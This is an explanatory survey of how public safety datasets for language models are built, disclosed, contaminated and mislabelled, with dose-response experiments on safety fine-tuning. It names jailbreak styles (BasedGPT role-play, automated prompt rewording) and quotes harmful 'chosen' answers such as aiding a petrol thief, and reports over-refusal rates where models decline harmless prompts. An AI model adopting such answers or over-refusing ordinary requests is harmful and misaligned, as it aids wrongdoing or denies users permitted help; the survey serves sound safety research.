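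According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the first two sources cover harmful content and the other two cover common jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safety training. NVIDIA also took harmless prompts from its own dataset for balance. It wrapped each unsafe prompt in a template that steers a model towards a safe answer. The templates for self-harm, for instance, encourage the use of suicide prevention helplines. A safety classifier then filtered the answers.

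For the next model, NVIDIA kept the four sources but changed how it produced the answers. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a set of small classifiers first decides what kind of response each prompt needs. The options include:

- offering support, such as a helpline number
- refusing with a brief explanation
- answering the harmless part of a request and ignoring the rest

A model then writes a short explanation of why the prompt may be unsafe, followed by an answer that fits the explanation and the chosen kind of response. NVIDIA added more types of jailbreak and synthetic prompts on over-refusal, demographic bias and copyright.

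Unlike Ai2, NVIDIA also included safety in reinforcement learning. One part of this training rewards the model for not refusing needlessly. For another part, NVIDIA took harmful prompts from the SFT data and attacked an early version of the model with a program that repeatedly reworded them. It then trained the model on the rewordings that worked best, which are specific to Nemotron 3 Super.

NVIDIA has released most of Nemotron 3 Nano's training data, but developers may be unable to publish all their data even if they want to. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) states that licensing and privacy restrictions prevent the release of some of the moderation model's training and test data.

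### What other developers disclose

Ai2 considers only a few other projects fully open, including Apertus, Stanford's Marin and LLM360's K2-V2. Meta, Google and Alibaba release the weights of Llama, Gemma and Qwen but not their fine-tuning data.

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documentation for these three model families and for three closed ones, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Chalkidis asked ten questions about each, including how the developers chose prompts, whether they filtered the preference data, how much they collected and whether they published it. The developers mostly explained how people labelled the data and how it entered training. They said much less about how they selected prompts, what they filtered out and who the labellers were. Chalkidis also found that recent documentation is less transparent. A developer would mention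 a public safety dataset when describing prompt selection, so readers can't tell whether one was used if that description is missing.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) is a typical example. It lists the unsafe content that Google wants the model to avoid, such as hate speech, personal information that could lead to harm, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Google says it used SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback to discourage such content, but names no dataset. Chalkidis left out the French company Mistral altogether because its documents contain almost nothing about alignment. In one, Mistral mentions only DPO on "a paired feedback dataset".

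The newest Chinese model in Chalkidis's survey is Qwen 3, from 2025. Alibaba did not release the base model for Qwen 3 32B, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

For closed models, the link to public data is mostly inferred, as with the natural assumption that data like HH-RLHF went into the first Claude. Chalkidis uses Bai and colleagues' paper as the main documentation for Claude 1 only because he found nothing else. The paper describes how Anthropic trained research models, which is weaker evidence than a statement about Claude 1 itself.

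Outsiders can't reliably infer a model's training data from its test scores. In Ai2's comparison, IBM's Granite 3.3 8B refused 66.4% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak's test set, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B refused 13.4%. IBM may have trained Granite on WildJailbreak or similar data, but Granite may just be a more cautious model, since it also refused 15.3% of the harmless prompts in that test, compared with 0.7% for Qwen.

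### Shared ancestors

Two models can share data even if their developers name different safety datasets. The best example is WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) notes that both WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak draw on it. Ai2 also uses WildChat directly as general training data, with 100,000 prompts in Tülu 3's SFT mixture and 302,406 in Olmo 3 Instruct's. NVIDIA used WildChat prompts for Nemotron 3 Nano's general chat data. The Ai2 and NVIDIA models therefore share a source that neither developer lists under safety.

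Olmo 3's and Nemotron 3 Nano's training data also both include some answers written by Qwen models, and a model trained to imitate these answers can learn behaviour the developer did not intend. NVIDIA found that some teacher models produced answers that promoted nationalistic narratives, and removed those containing phrases such as "our nation" or "our party". Ai2 filtered out reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. A model could also learn from its teacher which requests to refuse, and a search for political phrases would not catch this. Because Alibaba does not publish Qwen's safety data, even a fully open training recipe can include answers whose origin is partly unknown.

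Tracing which datasets a model was trained on takes work because many public datasets are compilations of others. For Tülu 3, Ai2 had to go through their parts by hand to check the licences. It rejected ShareGPT, a collection of saved ChatGPT conversations, because the users had never agreed to its use for training. It then had to remove ShareGPT prompts from UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset.

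### When training and test prompts share a source

Some test scores are also inflated because the training and test prompts come from the same sources. Suppose a training dataset combines the BasedGPT role-play with a request for vaccine misinformation, and a test combines it with a request for a phishing email. A model trained on that dataset could pass the test by learning to refuse anything that mentions BasedGPT, but it would still fail when someone invents a new character.

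Mohammad and Bayazıt tried to measure this effect. They built a detector that reads a language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt and predicts whether the prompt is harmful. After training on WildGuardMix, the detector had an F1 score of 98.4 out of 100 on WildJailbreak. F1 accounts for both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. They then selected 412 WildJailbreak prompts that had little wording in common with WildGuardMix and used types of attack absent from it. The score fell to 95.7 on these prompts.

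The loss of familiar prompts explains only part of that drop. Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma 2, classifiers that Mohammad and Bayazıt describe as having no overlap with WildGuardMix, also fell by 1.6 and 2.7 points on the same prompts. The selected prompts may be harder.

The test prompts may also overlap with OLMo 2's own training data, which almost certainly included WildJailbreak prompts. Mohammad and Bayazıt checked only for similarity to WildGuardMix, so OLMo 2's training could have helped the detector on both the full test and the 412 prompts. The detector scored 98.4 when it read the internal activity of OLMo 2 7B, but between 92.1 and 95.8 with three models from other developers.

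The usual way to reduce overlap is to search for shared wording. For *Tulu 3*, Ai2 looked for runs of eight or more identical tokens in training and test prompts. It treated two prompts as overlapping if such runs covered more than half of the test prompt. For example, a 20-token test prompt that shares a run of 12 tokens with a training prompt counts as overlapping because 60% of it matches. When a training dataset overlapped with more than 2% of a test, Ai2 removed the whole dataset or, if that would have noticeably hurt the model, only the matching prompts.

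This removed 0.7% of WildJailbreak, 1.1% of WildGuardMix and 5.4% of the WildChat conversations with GPT-4. The ordinary chat data overlapped more with the safety tests than the safety data did, perhaps because some of the tests include real users' prompts. Ai2 used nearly the same method for Olmo 3, but ignored matches on common phrases unrelated to the task.

Text matching finds copies but misses prompts that use the same trick in different words. Ai2 also tried using embeddings to compare prompts by meaning, but found it hard to tell paraphrases from prompts that were merely similar. WildJailbreak is especially hard to clean this way because its prompts recombine a shared set of tactics.

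The results in *Olmo 3* suggest that some advantage remains after matching. On WildJailbreak's test set, OLMo 2 7B refused 76.8% of harmful prompts, 63 percentage points more than Qwen 2.5 7B. Its lead was 33 points on DoAnythingNow, a set of jailbreaks from another source, and 9 points on HarmBench, which consists mostly of plain harmful requests. OLMo 2 seems to resist jailbreaks better than Qwen, but the WildJailbreak test probably exaggerates the difference because OLMo 2 was trained on data from the same source.

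The scoring has a similar weakness, because Ai2 judged these three tests with WildGuard, which learned from WildGuardMix what counts as a refusal or a safe answer. If WildGuardMix's labels contain a systematic error, a model trained on the same data could share the error and score higher because of it. StrongReject, a jailbreak test that Ai2 did not use while developing Olmo 3, has its own prompts and a different judge. OLMo 2 7B scored 89.4 out of 100 on it, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 78.2.

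## How accurate are the labels and answers?

The label on a preference pair only marks which of two answers is better, so it can be correct even when both are bad. Researchers who checked HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, two widely used sources of safety pairs, found that many "chosen" answers are harmful or useless. Their estimates of how many vary greatly, partly because they judged different samples by different standards.

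### An audit of HH-RLHF

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited HH-RLHF at McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Developers had by then used the dataset to train more than 200 models. The team read 400 conversations from the harmlessness part to work out a set of categories. It then sorted the "chosen" answers in a random tenth of that part, about 4,200 conversations:

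- **Acceptable (11.8%).** The model declines, or explains why the subject is harmful and offers advice.
- **Unhelpful (44.5%).** The answer is harmless only because the model fails. It may repeat the question, ask for more information or produce nonsense. One user asked for a list of perverse words and got a placeholder where a word should have been.
- **Harmful (43.7%).** The model does what the user asked or expresses a harmful opinion about a minority. In one conversation, a user wants to pay an illegal immigrant off the books. The assistant offers to help, then mentions that slaves are for sale on the dark web.

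Anthropic's collection method explains most of this, because workers had to pick the more harmful of two answers and could not reject both. The other answer was labelled "chosen", even if it was also harmful or was gibberish. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice", because the label suggests that someone picked a good answer. Each conversation then continued from the more harmful answer, which probably made harmful "chosen" answers more common, since an assistant that has just agreed to help with a crime is likely to go on helping.

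If the sample is representative, only about 5,000 of the roughly 42,000 "chosen" answers show a model handling a harmful request well. Failures outnumber them almost four to one. Small models that the team trained on the full dataset started apologising for not understanding the question.

The percentages are more reliable than the individual labels. The researchers labelled each answer themselves, once. When they labelled 400 answers a second time, Cohen's kappa was only 0.50, which with these proportions means the two labels matched for about 70% of the answers. The totals hardly changed, though, with 184 unhelpful answers in one set of labels and 183 in the other. In one disputed answer, the assistant said it would not call itself a supporter of Black Lives Matter because it would prefer a less confrontational approach. One reader found this acceptable and the other harmful.

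Stable totals show that members of one team judged responses by similar standards, but another team might use different ones. For example, this team counted asking for more information as a failure, although it can be a sensible response to an unclear request.

### Leaving "harmful" undefined

Leaving "harmful" undefined did give Anthropic the variety of attacks it wanted. Chehbouni and colleagues used a clustering program to group the workers' prompts by similarity and found ten main topics, including theft, drugs, privacy, violence and racist language. One of the ten, which they named "irrelevant", contains questions such as what noises dinosaurs made and whether time only flows forward.

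The dataset has no labels for severity, so a pair about what someone would write in alphabet soup counts as much in training as a pair about a violent crime. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that this also makes the dataset a poor test of safety. They object to the mix of topics too, because preventing a model from leaking private data may require different methods and expertise from reducing social bias.

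Without a definition, workers also had no common standard for comparing answers. Suppose one answer contains a racist joke and the other gives weak advice on shoplifting. Two conscientious workers could disagree about which is more harmful, so the label would depend on which of them was asked. Averaging over many workers can cancel out individual quirks, but it can't supply the missing standard.

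The harmless prompts may also have led the audit to count some good answers as bad. The audit used the workers' idea of what was harmful and checked whether the model had refused to engage. A correct answer about dinosaur noises does not fit any of the audit's three categories.

### The PiKacHHU filter

In 2026, Kumar and colleagues needed clean pairs for an experiment on the order of training data. They took 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF. They then used GPT-4o-mini to label each answer safe or unsafe under a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment, and kept only the pairs in which the "chosen" answer was labelled safe and the "rejected" one unsafe.

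The judge rated 82.2% of the "chosen" answers in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the "rejected" answers in HH-RLHF safe. The filter kept 16% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 8% of HH-RLHF, and these 10,931 pairs make up the published dataset PiKacHHU.

Only about 0.3% of pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF appear to have inverted safety labels, judging by the figures from Kumar and colleagues, although they describe the dataset's labels as "effectively inverted". Their judge considered the "chosen" answer unsafe in 82.2% of pairs and the "rejected" answer safe in 2.1%. These add up to 84.3%, but the filter removed only 84.0% of pairs, so about 0.3% must have had both faults. The same arithmetic gives the rest of this table, in percent of pairs.

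| GPT-4o-mini's verdict | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| "Chosen" safe, "rejected" unsafe (kept) | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| Both unsafe | 81.9 | 4.8 |
| Both safe | 1.8 | 85.4 |
| "Chosen" unsafe, "rejected" safe | 0.3 | 1.8 |

Most of the discarded PKU-SafeRLHF pairs therefore compare two unsafe answers, and most of the discarded HH-RLHF pairs compare two safe ones. The HH-RLHF sample is larger than the entire harmlessness part of the dataset, so it must include pairs from the helpfulness part, where workers asked about things like cooking and holidays. Both answers to such questions should be safe, which explains the HH-RLHF result. The 87.2% figure is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the harmlessness labels.

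The filter also depends on a single judge model. Kumar and colleagues checked it against human labels on 200 answers, and it agreed on 93%. The judge had called 100 of the answers safe, but people labelled 13 of those unsafe. It called only one answer unsafe that people considered safe. If it passed unsafe answers equally often in the datasets, roughly one in eight "chosen" answers in PiKacHHU would still be harmful. The true rate could be quite different, because the 200 answers came from the models in the experiment and not from the datasets. Three other judge models agreed with the human labels on 82% to 91% of the answers, so a different judge would have kept a different set of pairs.

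### What DPO would teach from these pairs

Kumar and colleagues give one bad example from each dataset. In the PKU-SafeRLHF pair, a user asks how to hide a licence plate to steal petrol. The "chosen" answer is a muddled suggestion about hiding the plate in the boot of the car. The "rejected" answer is only a question about whether anything would actually help, so neither answer is a refusal. DPO would make the suggestion more likely relative to the question, and the model would learn that a bad attempt to help a thief is better than no help.

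In one HH-RLHF pair, a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The "chosen" answer is "Sure, what's your question?" and the "rejected" one is a polite refusal. Training on this pair with DPO would teach the model to favour agreeing to the type of request it should decline.

This pair probably comes from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, because Chehbouni and colleagues list the same question among the red-team prompts. If it does, the worker was supposed to pick the more harmful answer and probably misread the instructions or clicked on the wrong one. Kumar and colleagues instead explain the pair by saying that "rejected" in HH-RLHF means less helpful, not less safe, but that is true only of the helpfulness part.

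A judge could reasonably call both answers to the Warren question safe, since neither reveals an address. Some pairs in the table's "both safe" row may therefore also teach the wrong lesson, so the 1.8% in the bottom row probably underestimates how many do.

A mislabelled pair can also have more influence than a correct one, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Suppose that many correct pairs train the model to refuse requests for addresses, and Δ for those pairs rises to 10. With β = 0.1, their weight, σ(−β·Δ), falls to 0.27. If the same training lowers Δ for the Warren pair to −10, its weight rises to 0.73, which is 2.7 times the weight of each correct pair.

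Pairs with two harmful answers have a less predictable effect, since DPO can make the milder answer more likely or make both less likely. In the second case the model may start refusing, but only if it has learned how to refuse from other data.

### Earlier checks

GPT-4 had already served as a judge for Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, who cleaned a version of HH-RLHF with 76,256 training pairs. They asked GPT-4 four times which answer in each pair was better, ignoring the original label. They then removed four kinds of pair:

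- empty pairs, where one answer was blank (54)
- repetitive pairs, where the two answers were identical (548)
- toxic pairs, where GPT-4 judged both answers toxic or harmful (634)
- vague pairs, where GPT-4 chose each answer twice (2,368)

These made up less than 5% of the training pairs. In another 27%, GPT-4 preferred the "rejected" answer at least three times out of four. The team treated GPT-4's choice as correct and kept those pairs.

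GPT-4 labelled a much larger share of pairs toxic in the harmlessness test set, 903 of 2,307 (39%). This is close to the 43.7% of "chosen" answers that the McGill and Mila team considered harmful. The training version probably consisted mainly of helpfulness data, which would explain why so few of its pairs were labelled toxic.

Excluding the four kinds of bad pair, GPT-4 agreed with the workers on 62% of the harmlessness test set. Anthropic found almost the same agreement, 63%, between its own researchers and its workers on helpfulness and harmlessness data combined. Not every disagreement is an error, because Liu and colleagues told GPT-4 to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, while the workers only had to pick the more harmful answer.

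DPO worked better on the cleaned data. A reward model scored LLaMA 7B's answers to the harmlessness test prompts at −9.7 after training on the original pairs and −8.9 after training on the cleaned ones. The scale has no natural unit, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. The cleaning both removed pairs and changed labels, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

Safe answers can still contain factual errors. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) reports them in over 40% of the "chosen" answers in a sample of 50 examples from a filtered selection of HH-RLHF. The sample is too small and selective to give a rate for the whole dataset, but a model trained on such answers may learn the errors too.

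In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) assessed the "chosen" answers in both datasets with Perspective, which scores text for toxicity, and a classifier from the Peking University group behind BeaverTails. They also used the human safety labels on the answers in PKU-SafeRLHF. The table compares these estimates.

| "Chosen" answers in | Judge | Harmful | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
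| HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | The researchers | 43.7% | Chehbouni and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness test set | GPT-4 | 39.1% | Liu and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | Beaver classifier | 33.9% | Duan and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF, single-turn, both parts | GPT-4o-mini | 6.6% | Kumar and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | Perspective | 4.0% | Duan and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 43,452 pairs | GPT-4o-mini | 82.2% | Kumar and colleagues |
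| PKU-SafeRLHF, about 330,000 pairs | The dataset's labellers | 47.1% | Duan and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Beaver classifier | 8.0% | Duan and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Perspective | 1.6% | Duan and colleagues |

The lowest figures are the least credible. Perspective is built to detect openly toxic language, so it misses politely worded advice on how to commit a crime. The Beaver classifier catches more of such advice but still flagged only 47% of the PKU-SafeRLHF answers that people had labelled unsafe.

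The gap between 82.2% and 47.1% is harder to interpret, because the two figures come from different judges and different versions of the dataset. According to the human labels, 37% of pairs had a safe "chosen" answer and an unsafe "rejected" one, more than twice the share that passed the GPT-4o-mini filter. By either measure, a large share of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF contain two unsafe answers.

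### Can a model learn from two bad answers?

Defenders of these datasets can argue that the labels were only meant to be comparative. If "chosen" means "less harmful of the two", the label on a pair of harmful answers is correct as long as the less harmful one was chosen. Such pairs also occur in private data. Duan and colleagues cite Meta's figures for Llama 2, in which both answers were unsafe in 35% of the safety pairs and both were safe in 47%.

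For reward models, the Bradley–Terry model supports this reply, because only the difference between the two rewards matters. Rewards of −4 and −6 give the better answer a probability of σ(2), or 0.88, of being preferred, and so do rewards of 6 and 4. A reward model can therefore learn that a clumsy lie to a landlord is less harmful than a convincing one without treating either as good. To rank an honest refusal above both, it must either train on some pairs that contain refusals or generalise correctly from pairs that don't.

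Some evidence also suggests that reward models tolerate wrong labels. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) compared four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, by scale, label noise and information content. To measure the effect of noise, they swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a random 30% of pairs and trained four kinds of reward model with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Depending on the model, accuracy fell to between 79% and 93% of its previous level on HH-RLHF, and to between 85% and 94% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

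A short calculation shows why random errors do limited damage. If people prefer answer A with probability P, and a fraction p of labels is flipped at random, A wins in the data with probability

P(1 − p) + (1 − P)p.

For P = 0.9 and p = 0.3, this is 0.66. A still wins more often than it loses, so a reward model with enough data will rank it first, but with less confidence. Shen and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as they flipped more labels.

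The accuracy figures overstate performance, however, because guessing is right half the time. A reward model that chose correctly in about 70% of pairs and kept 79% of that accuracy would be correct in about 55%, only slightly better than guessing. Real errors are also not random. If workers regularly choose gibberish because it can't hurt anyone, adding more of their labels will teach the model that preference more firmly.

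On the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF were more useful than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. A dataset can evidently be good for teaching models to rank answers even if many of its "chosen" answers are unsafe.

Shen and colleagues assessed information content by measuring how similar the two answers in each pair were. HH-RLHF had many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Choosing less similar pairs clearly helped only the smallest model, though one would expect models to learn little from near-identical pairs.

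Duan and colleagues tested more directly what happens when the "chosen" answers improve. They trained Alpaca 7B, an early assistant based on LLaMA, using one human-labelled pair for each of 14,016 prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF. In one version of the training data, they kept the "rejected" answers but replaced the "chosen" ones with answers Alpaca generated when instructed to avoid harmful content. A reward model then scored each trained model's answers for harmfulness, and GPT-4 compared them with the original Alpaca's.

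| Training | Harmfulness score | Preferred to Alpaca by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | – |
| SFT on the human-labelled "chosen" answers | −0.35 | 35.1% |
| DPO on the 14,016 human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | 32.4% |
| DPO with "chosen" answers replaced | −2.97 | 52.4% |
| DPO on all 297,394 human-labelled training pairs | −3.16 | 40.2% |

Comparative labels did make the model less harmful, so the reply is partly right. But replacing the "chosen" answers nearly doubled the improvement in the harmfulness score. Training on the original answers required about 21 times as many pairs to reach a similar score, and GPT-4 still preferred the model trained on the replacements.

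Better answers may explain only part of the difference. The replacement data had 11 "chosen" answers for each prompt instead of one, so the model was also trained on more varied answers. The reward model that scored harmfulness was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels and was correct on only 70% of test pairs.

The defence that labels need only be right by comparison also fails for SFT, because SFT trains only on the "chosen" answers. In Duan's experiment, SFT reduced harmfulness less than DPO on the same pairs did. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 38.6 to 33.2, while DPO left the score unchanged.

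The quality of the "chosen" answers matters even to developers who plan to use DPO, because a common recipe begins with SFT on those answers. Chehbouni and colleagues followed this recipe in their experiment. On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, it first trains the model to give answers that are mostly harmful or useless, and only then teaches it which answers are worse.

### BeaverTails and newer datasets

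Developers who use BeaverTails can avoid part of this problem by discarding the answers labelled unsafe before SFT. But a safe answer can still be unhelpful. Chehbouni and colleagues trained a small classifier on their HH-RLHF labels and applied it to the BeaverTails answers that people had considered harmless. It classed 19% as unhelpful. This is a rough estimate because the classifier was trained on a different dataset, where it misclassified about a fifth of the unhelpful answers.

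Kumar and colleagues built 45,175 preference pairs from BeaverTails by matching safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. After standard DPO, two models gave the "chosen" answer the higher probability in only 61% and 63% of test pairs, compared with 86% and 89% on PiKacHHU. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier. The gap could also arise because GPT-4o-mini selected every pair in PiKacHHU. One model's judgements are probably more consistent than those of many crowdworkers, and so easier to learn, whether or not they are more accurate.

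The error rates for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF do not apply to WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix or Aegis, whose creators collected their data differently. A model wrote WildJailbreak's refusals, so no worker had to choose between two bad answers. Its errors are more likely to be harmless prompts that the generating model treated as harmful, or answers that comply when they should refuse. Developers can also introduce errors when they reuse the prompts. In Ai2's preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think, for example, the labels only show which model wrote each answer, so they are not reliable even as relative judgements of harm.

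## How much safety data does a model need?

A few hundred examples can teach a language model to refuse most openly harmful requests. Teaching it to refuse disguised ones takes far more data. About 70 badly chosen examples can make a model less safe.

### The first dose experiment

Bianchi and colleagues obtained the first clear result in 2023. They mixed 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of their safety examples into 20,000 general instructions and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mixtures. They scored the answers with a model they had trained on the success ratings of Anthropic's red-team attempts. These ratings run from 0 (harmless) to 4.

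Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. The team summarises the amount needed as about 3% safety examples, or a few hundred. With 500, LLaMA 7B scored 1.22 for harmfulness on 100 malicious instructions. MPT-7B-Chat, an assistant trained partly on HH-RLHF, scored 1.65 and often replied that it did not understand the question.

Adding safety data did not visibly reduce general ability. ChatGPT, as judge, preferred LLaMA 7B's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 30% of the time when LLaMA was trained without safety data and 33% of the time when it was trained with 2,000 safety examples, a difference within the margin of error. But with 2,000 examples, which made up 9% of the training mixture, the model wrongly refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

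Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests, not adversarial prompts. They used at most 2,000 safety examples, so they could not tell where the benefit stops.

### Disguised requests

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, describes a much larger experiment on Llama 2 7B. The team first removed every refusal from its general training data, because some of those answers refused and then complied. It then added increasing amounts of WildJailbreak to 150,000 of the remaining examples. The score was the average of the share of harmful requests that the model did not fulfil and the share of harmless requests that it did not refuse.

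As few as 2,000 safety examples raised this score a good deal, which agrees with the earlier result. Raising it above 95% took up to 60,000 examples, more than a quarter of the mixture.

The kind of prompt mattered as much as the number. In a second experiment, the team combined 300,000 general examples with up to 200,000 from WildJailbreak, leaving out some types of prompt each time. The table shows the percentages of harmful requests fulfilled and harmless requests refused.

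| Safety data added | Direct harmful requests (HarmBench) fulfilled | WildJailbreak test attacks fulfilled | Harmless lookalikes of those attacks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| Older public data, including HH-RLHF | 66.0 | 67.7 | 0.4 |
| WildJailbreak, direct prompts only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial prompts only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
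| WildJailbreak, all types | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

After training on direct prompts, the model refused almost all direct requests but still fulfilled most of the disguised ones. More data of the same type would probably not have closed that gap. Training on the older public data made the model slightly worse at refusing direct requests than using no safety data, as one might expect, since the "chosen" answers used for SFT are often harmful.

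The 1.7% figure makes the full dataset look more effective than it is, because its training and test prompts share tactics. Training on WildJailbreak cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 66% to 14% on DoAnythingNow, which comes from another source.

### A thousand examples for reasoning models

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five reasoning models on the 1,000 examples in STAR-1. DeepSeek had made these models by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In this table, safety is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that Llama Guard labelled safe, averaged over four sets of prompts. Reasoning is the average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, code and advanced knowledge.

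| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

Fine-tuning on STAR-1 raised safety by 40 percentage points on average and lowered reasoning by 1.1 points. SafeChain, the older dataset with 40,000 examples, improved safety less. On the two smallest models, training on a random 1,000 SafeChain examples brought safety to 66% and 67%, and training on all 40,000 brought it to only 71%. Training on STAR-1 examples that GPT-4o had scored lower brought safety to 76% and 84%, so the strict filter contributed to the result.

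These comparisons don't measure over-refusal, which is a concern because STAR-1 contains only harmful prompts. When Wang and colleagues tested two of their models on XSTest, the models answered only 69% of the harmless prompts. Adding as many as 915 harmless variants of STAR-1's own prompts raised that share to 78%, while average safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

The loss in reasoning accuracy can also be much larger. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a different 7B reasoning model, s1.1, on STAR-1. Its safety rose from 38.3% to 98.4%, but its average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 40.7%. They suspected that the examples differed too much from the model's way of writing, so they had the model rephrase them before training. Rephrasing recovered 30 points of the accuracy lost with a dataset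 of curt refusals, but only 3.4 points of the accuracy lost with STAR-1.

The gap between the two STAR-1 results is more likely due to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Xie and colleagues used a rate five times as high. The reasoning tests also differed, so the two drops in score are not strictly comparable.

### Small and full versions of the same dataset

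*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning on random samples of 2,400 examples with fine-tuning on the full datasets they came from. The datasets were WildJailbreak (262,000 examples) and the Edge (19,000) and Core (26,000) parts of TRIDENT, a collection of model-written harmful instructions. The team fine-tuned two models: a Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions but not for safety, and the base model Qwen 3.5 9B.

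Each cell below gives the percentage for 2,400 examples, then for the full dataset.

| Dataset | Llama, unsafe answers | Llama, harmless prompts refused | Qwen, unsafe answers | Qwen, harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge | 2.3 → 2.0 | 52.1 → 49.2 | 5.1 → 2.8 | 35.4 → 40.4 |
| TRIDENT-Core | 3.1 → 2.5 | 47.8 → 50.7 | 4.2 → 3.9 | 35.3 → 37.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 17.7 → 10.8 | 36.8 → 28.5 | 10.2 → 10.1 | 33.2 → 28.5 |

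Only the Llama model trained on WildJailbreak became much safer with more data, and the extra examples may not be the only cause. A larger dataset also means more training steps if the other training settings stay the same, as *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) notes in a study that varies the number of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs from 100 to 63,094.

Li and colleagues also built a set of 2,400 examples, half of them harmful prompts and half harmless prompts that look harmful. After training on it, Llama gave unsafe answers 4.4% of the time and Qwen 9.7%. These rates were worse than with TRIDENT, but the models refused far fewer harmless prompts (27.7% and 15.9%). When trained on 2,400 harmful prompts and no harmless ones, Llama gave unsafe answers only 2.1% of the time but refused 56.5% of the harmless prompts. At this scale, changing the contents of the dataset affected the model's behaviour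 more than making the dataset a hundred times larger did.

### BeaverTails against Aegis

Developers also use safety data to preserve a model's existing refusals while they fine-tune it for another purpose. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well two public datasets do this. They fine-tuned three assistants on seven tasks, including school mathematics, medical questions, code and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or 69 to 102 safety examples per task.

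The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts from three test sets that led to an answer Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe, averaged over the seven tasks.

| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, refusals only, balanced by type of harm | 27.9 | 22.7 | 71.7 |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
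| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, refusals only, balanced by type of harm | 6.0 | 5.7 | 32.9 |
| Aegis, longest answers | 53.7 | 57.3 | 83.1 |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

Random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled the rate of unsafe answers for Llama, while the same number from Aegis cut it by more than half. When Zhang and colleagues varied the ratio on the mathematics task, more BeaverTails data made the models less safe. A little Aegis data made them much safer, but adding more sometimes reversed part of the gain. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) likewise reports that more safety examples did not always improve safety, and that too many made models refuse harmless queries.

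The two datasets differ in more than quality, because BeaverTails includes answers labelled unsafe. Zhang and colleagues describe sampling it at random and don't mention removing the unsafe answers. If they kept those answers, they trained the models to comply with harmful requests, and the damage came from ignoring the labels.

The refusal rows support this reading. Restricting both datasets to refusals shrank the gap between them from 52 points to 22 for Llama, and from 36 to 17 for Qwen. The refusal samples also had a better balance of harms, which may explain some of the improvement. Even so, refusals from BeaverTails left Llama and Qwen slightly less safe than no safety data.

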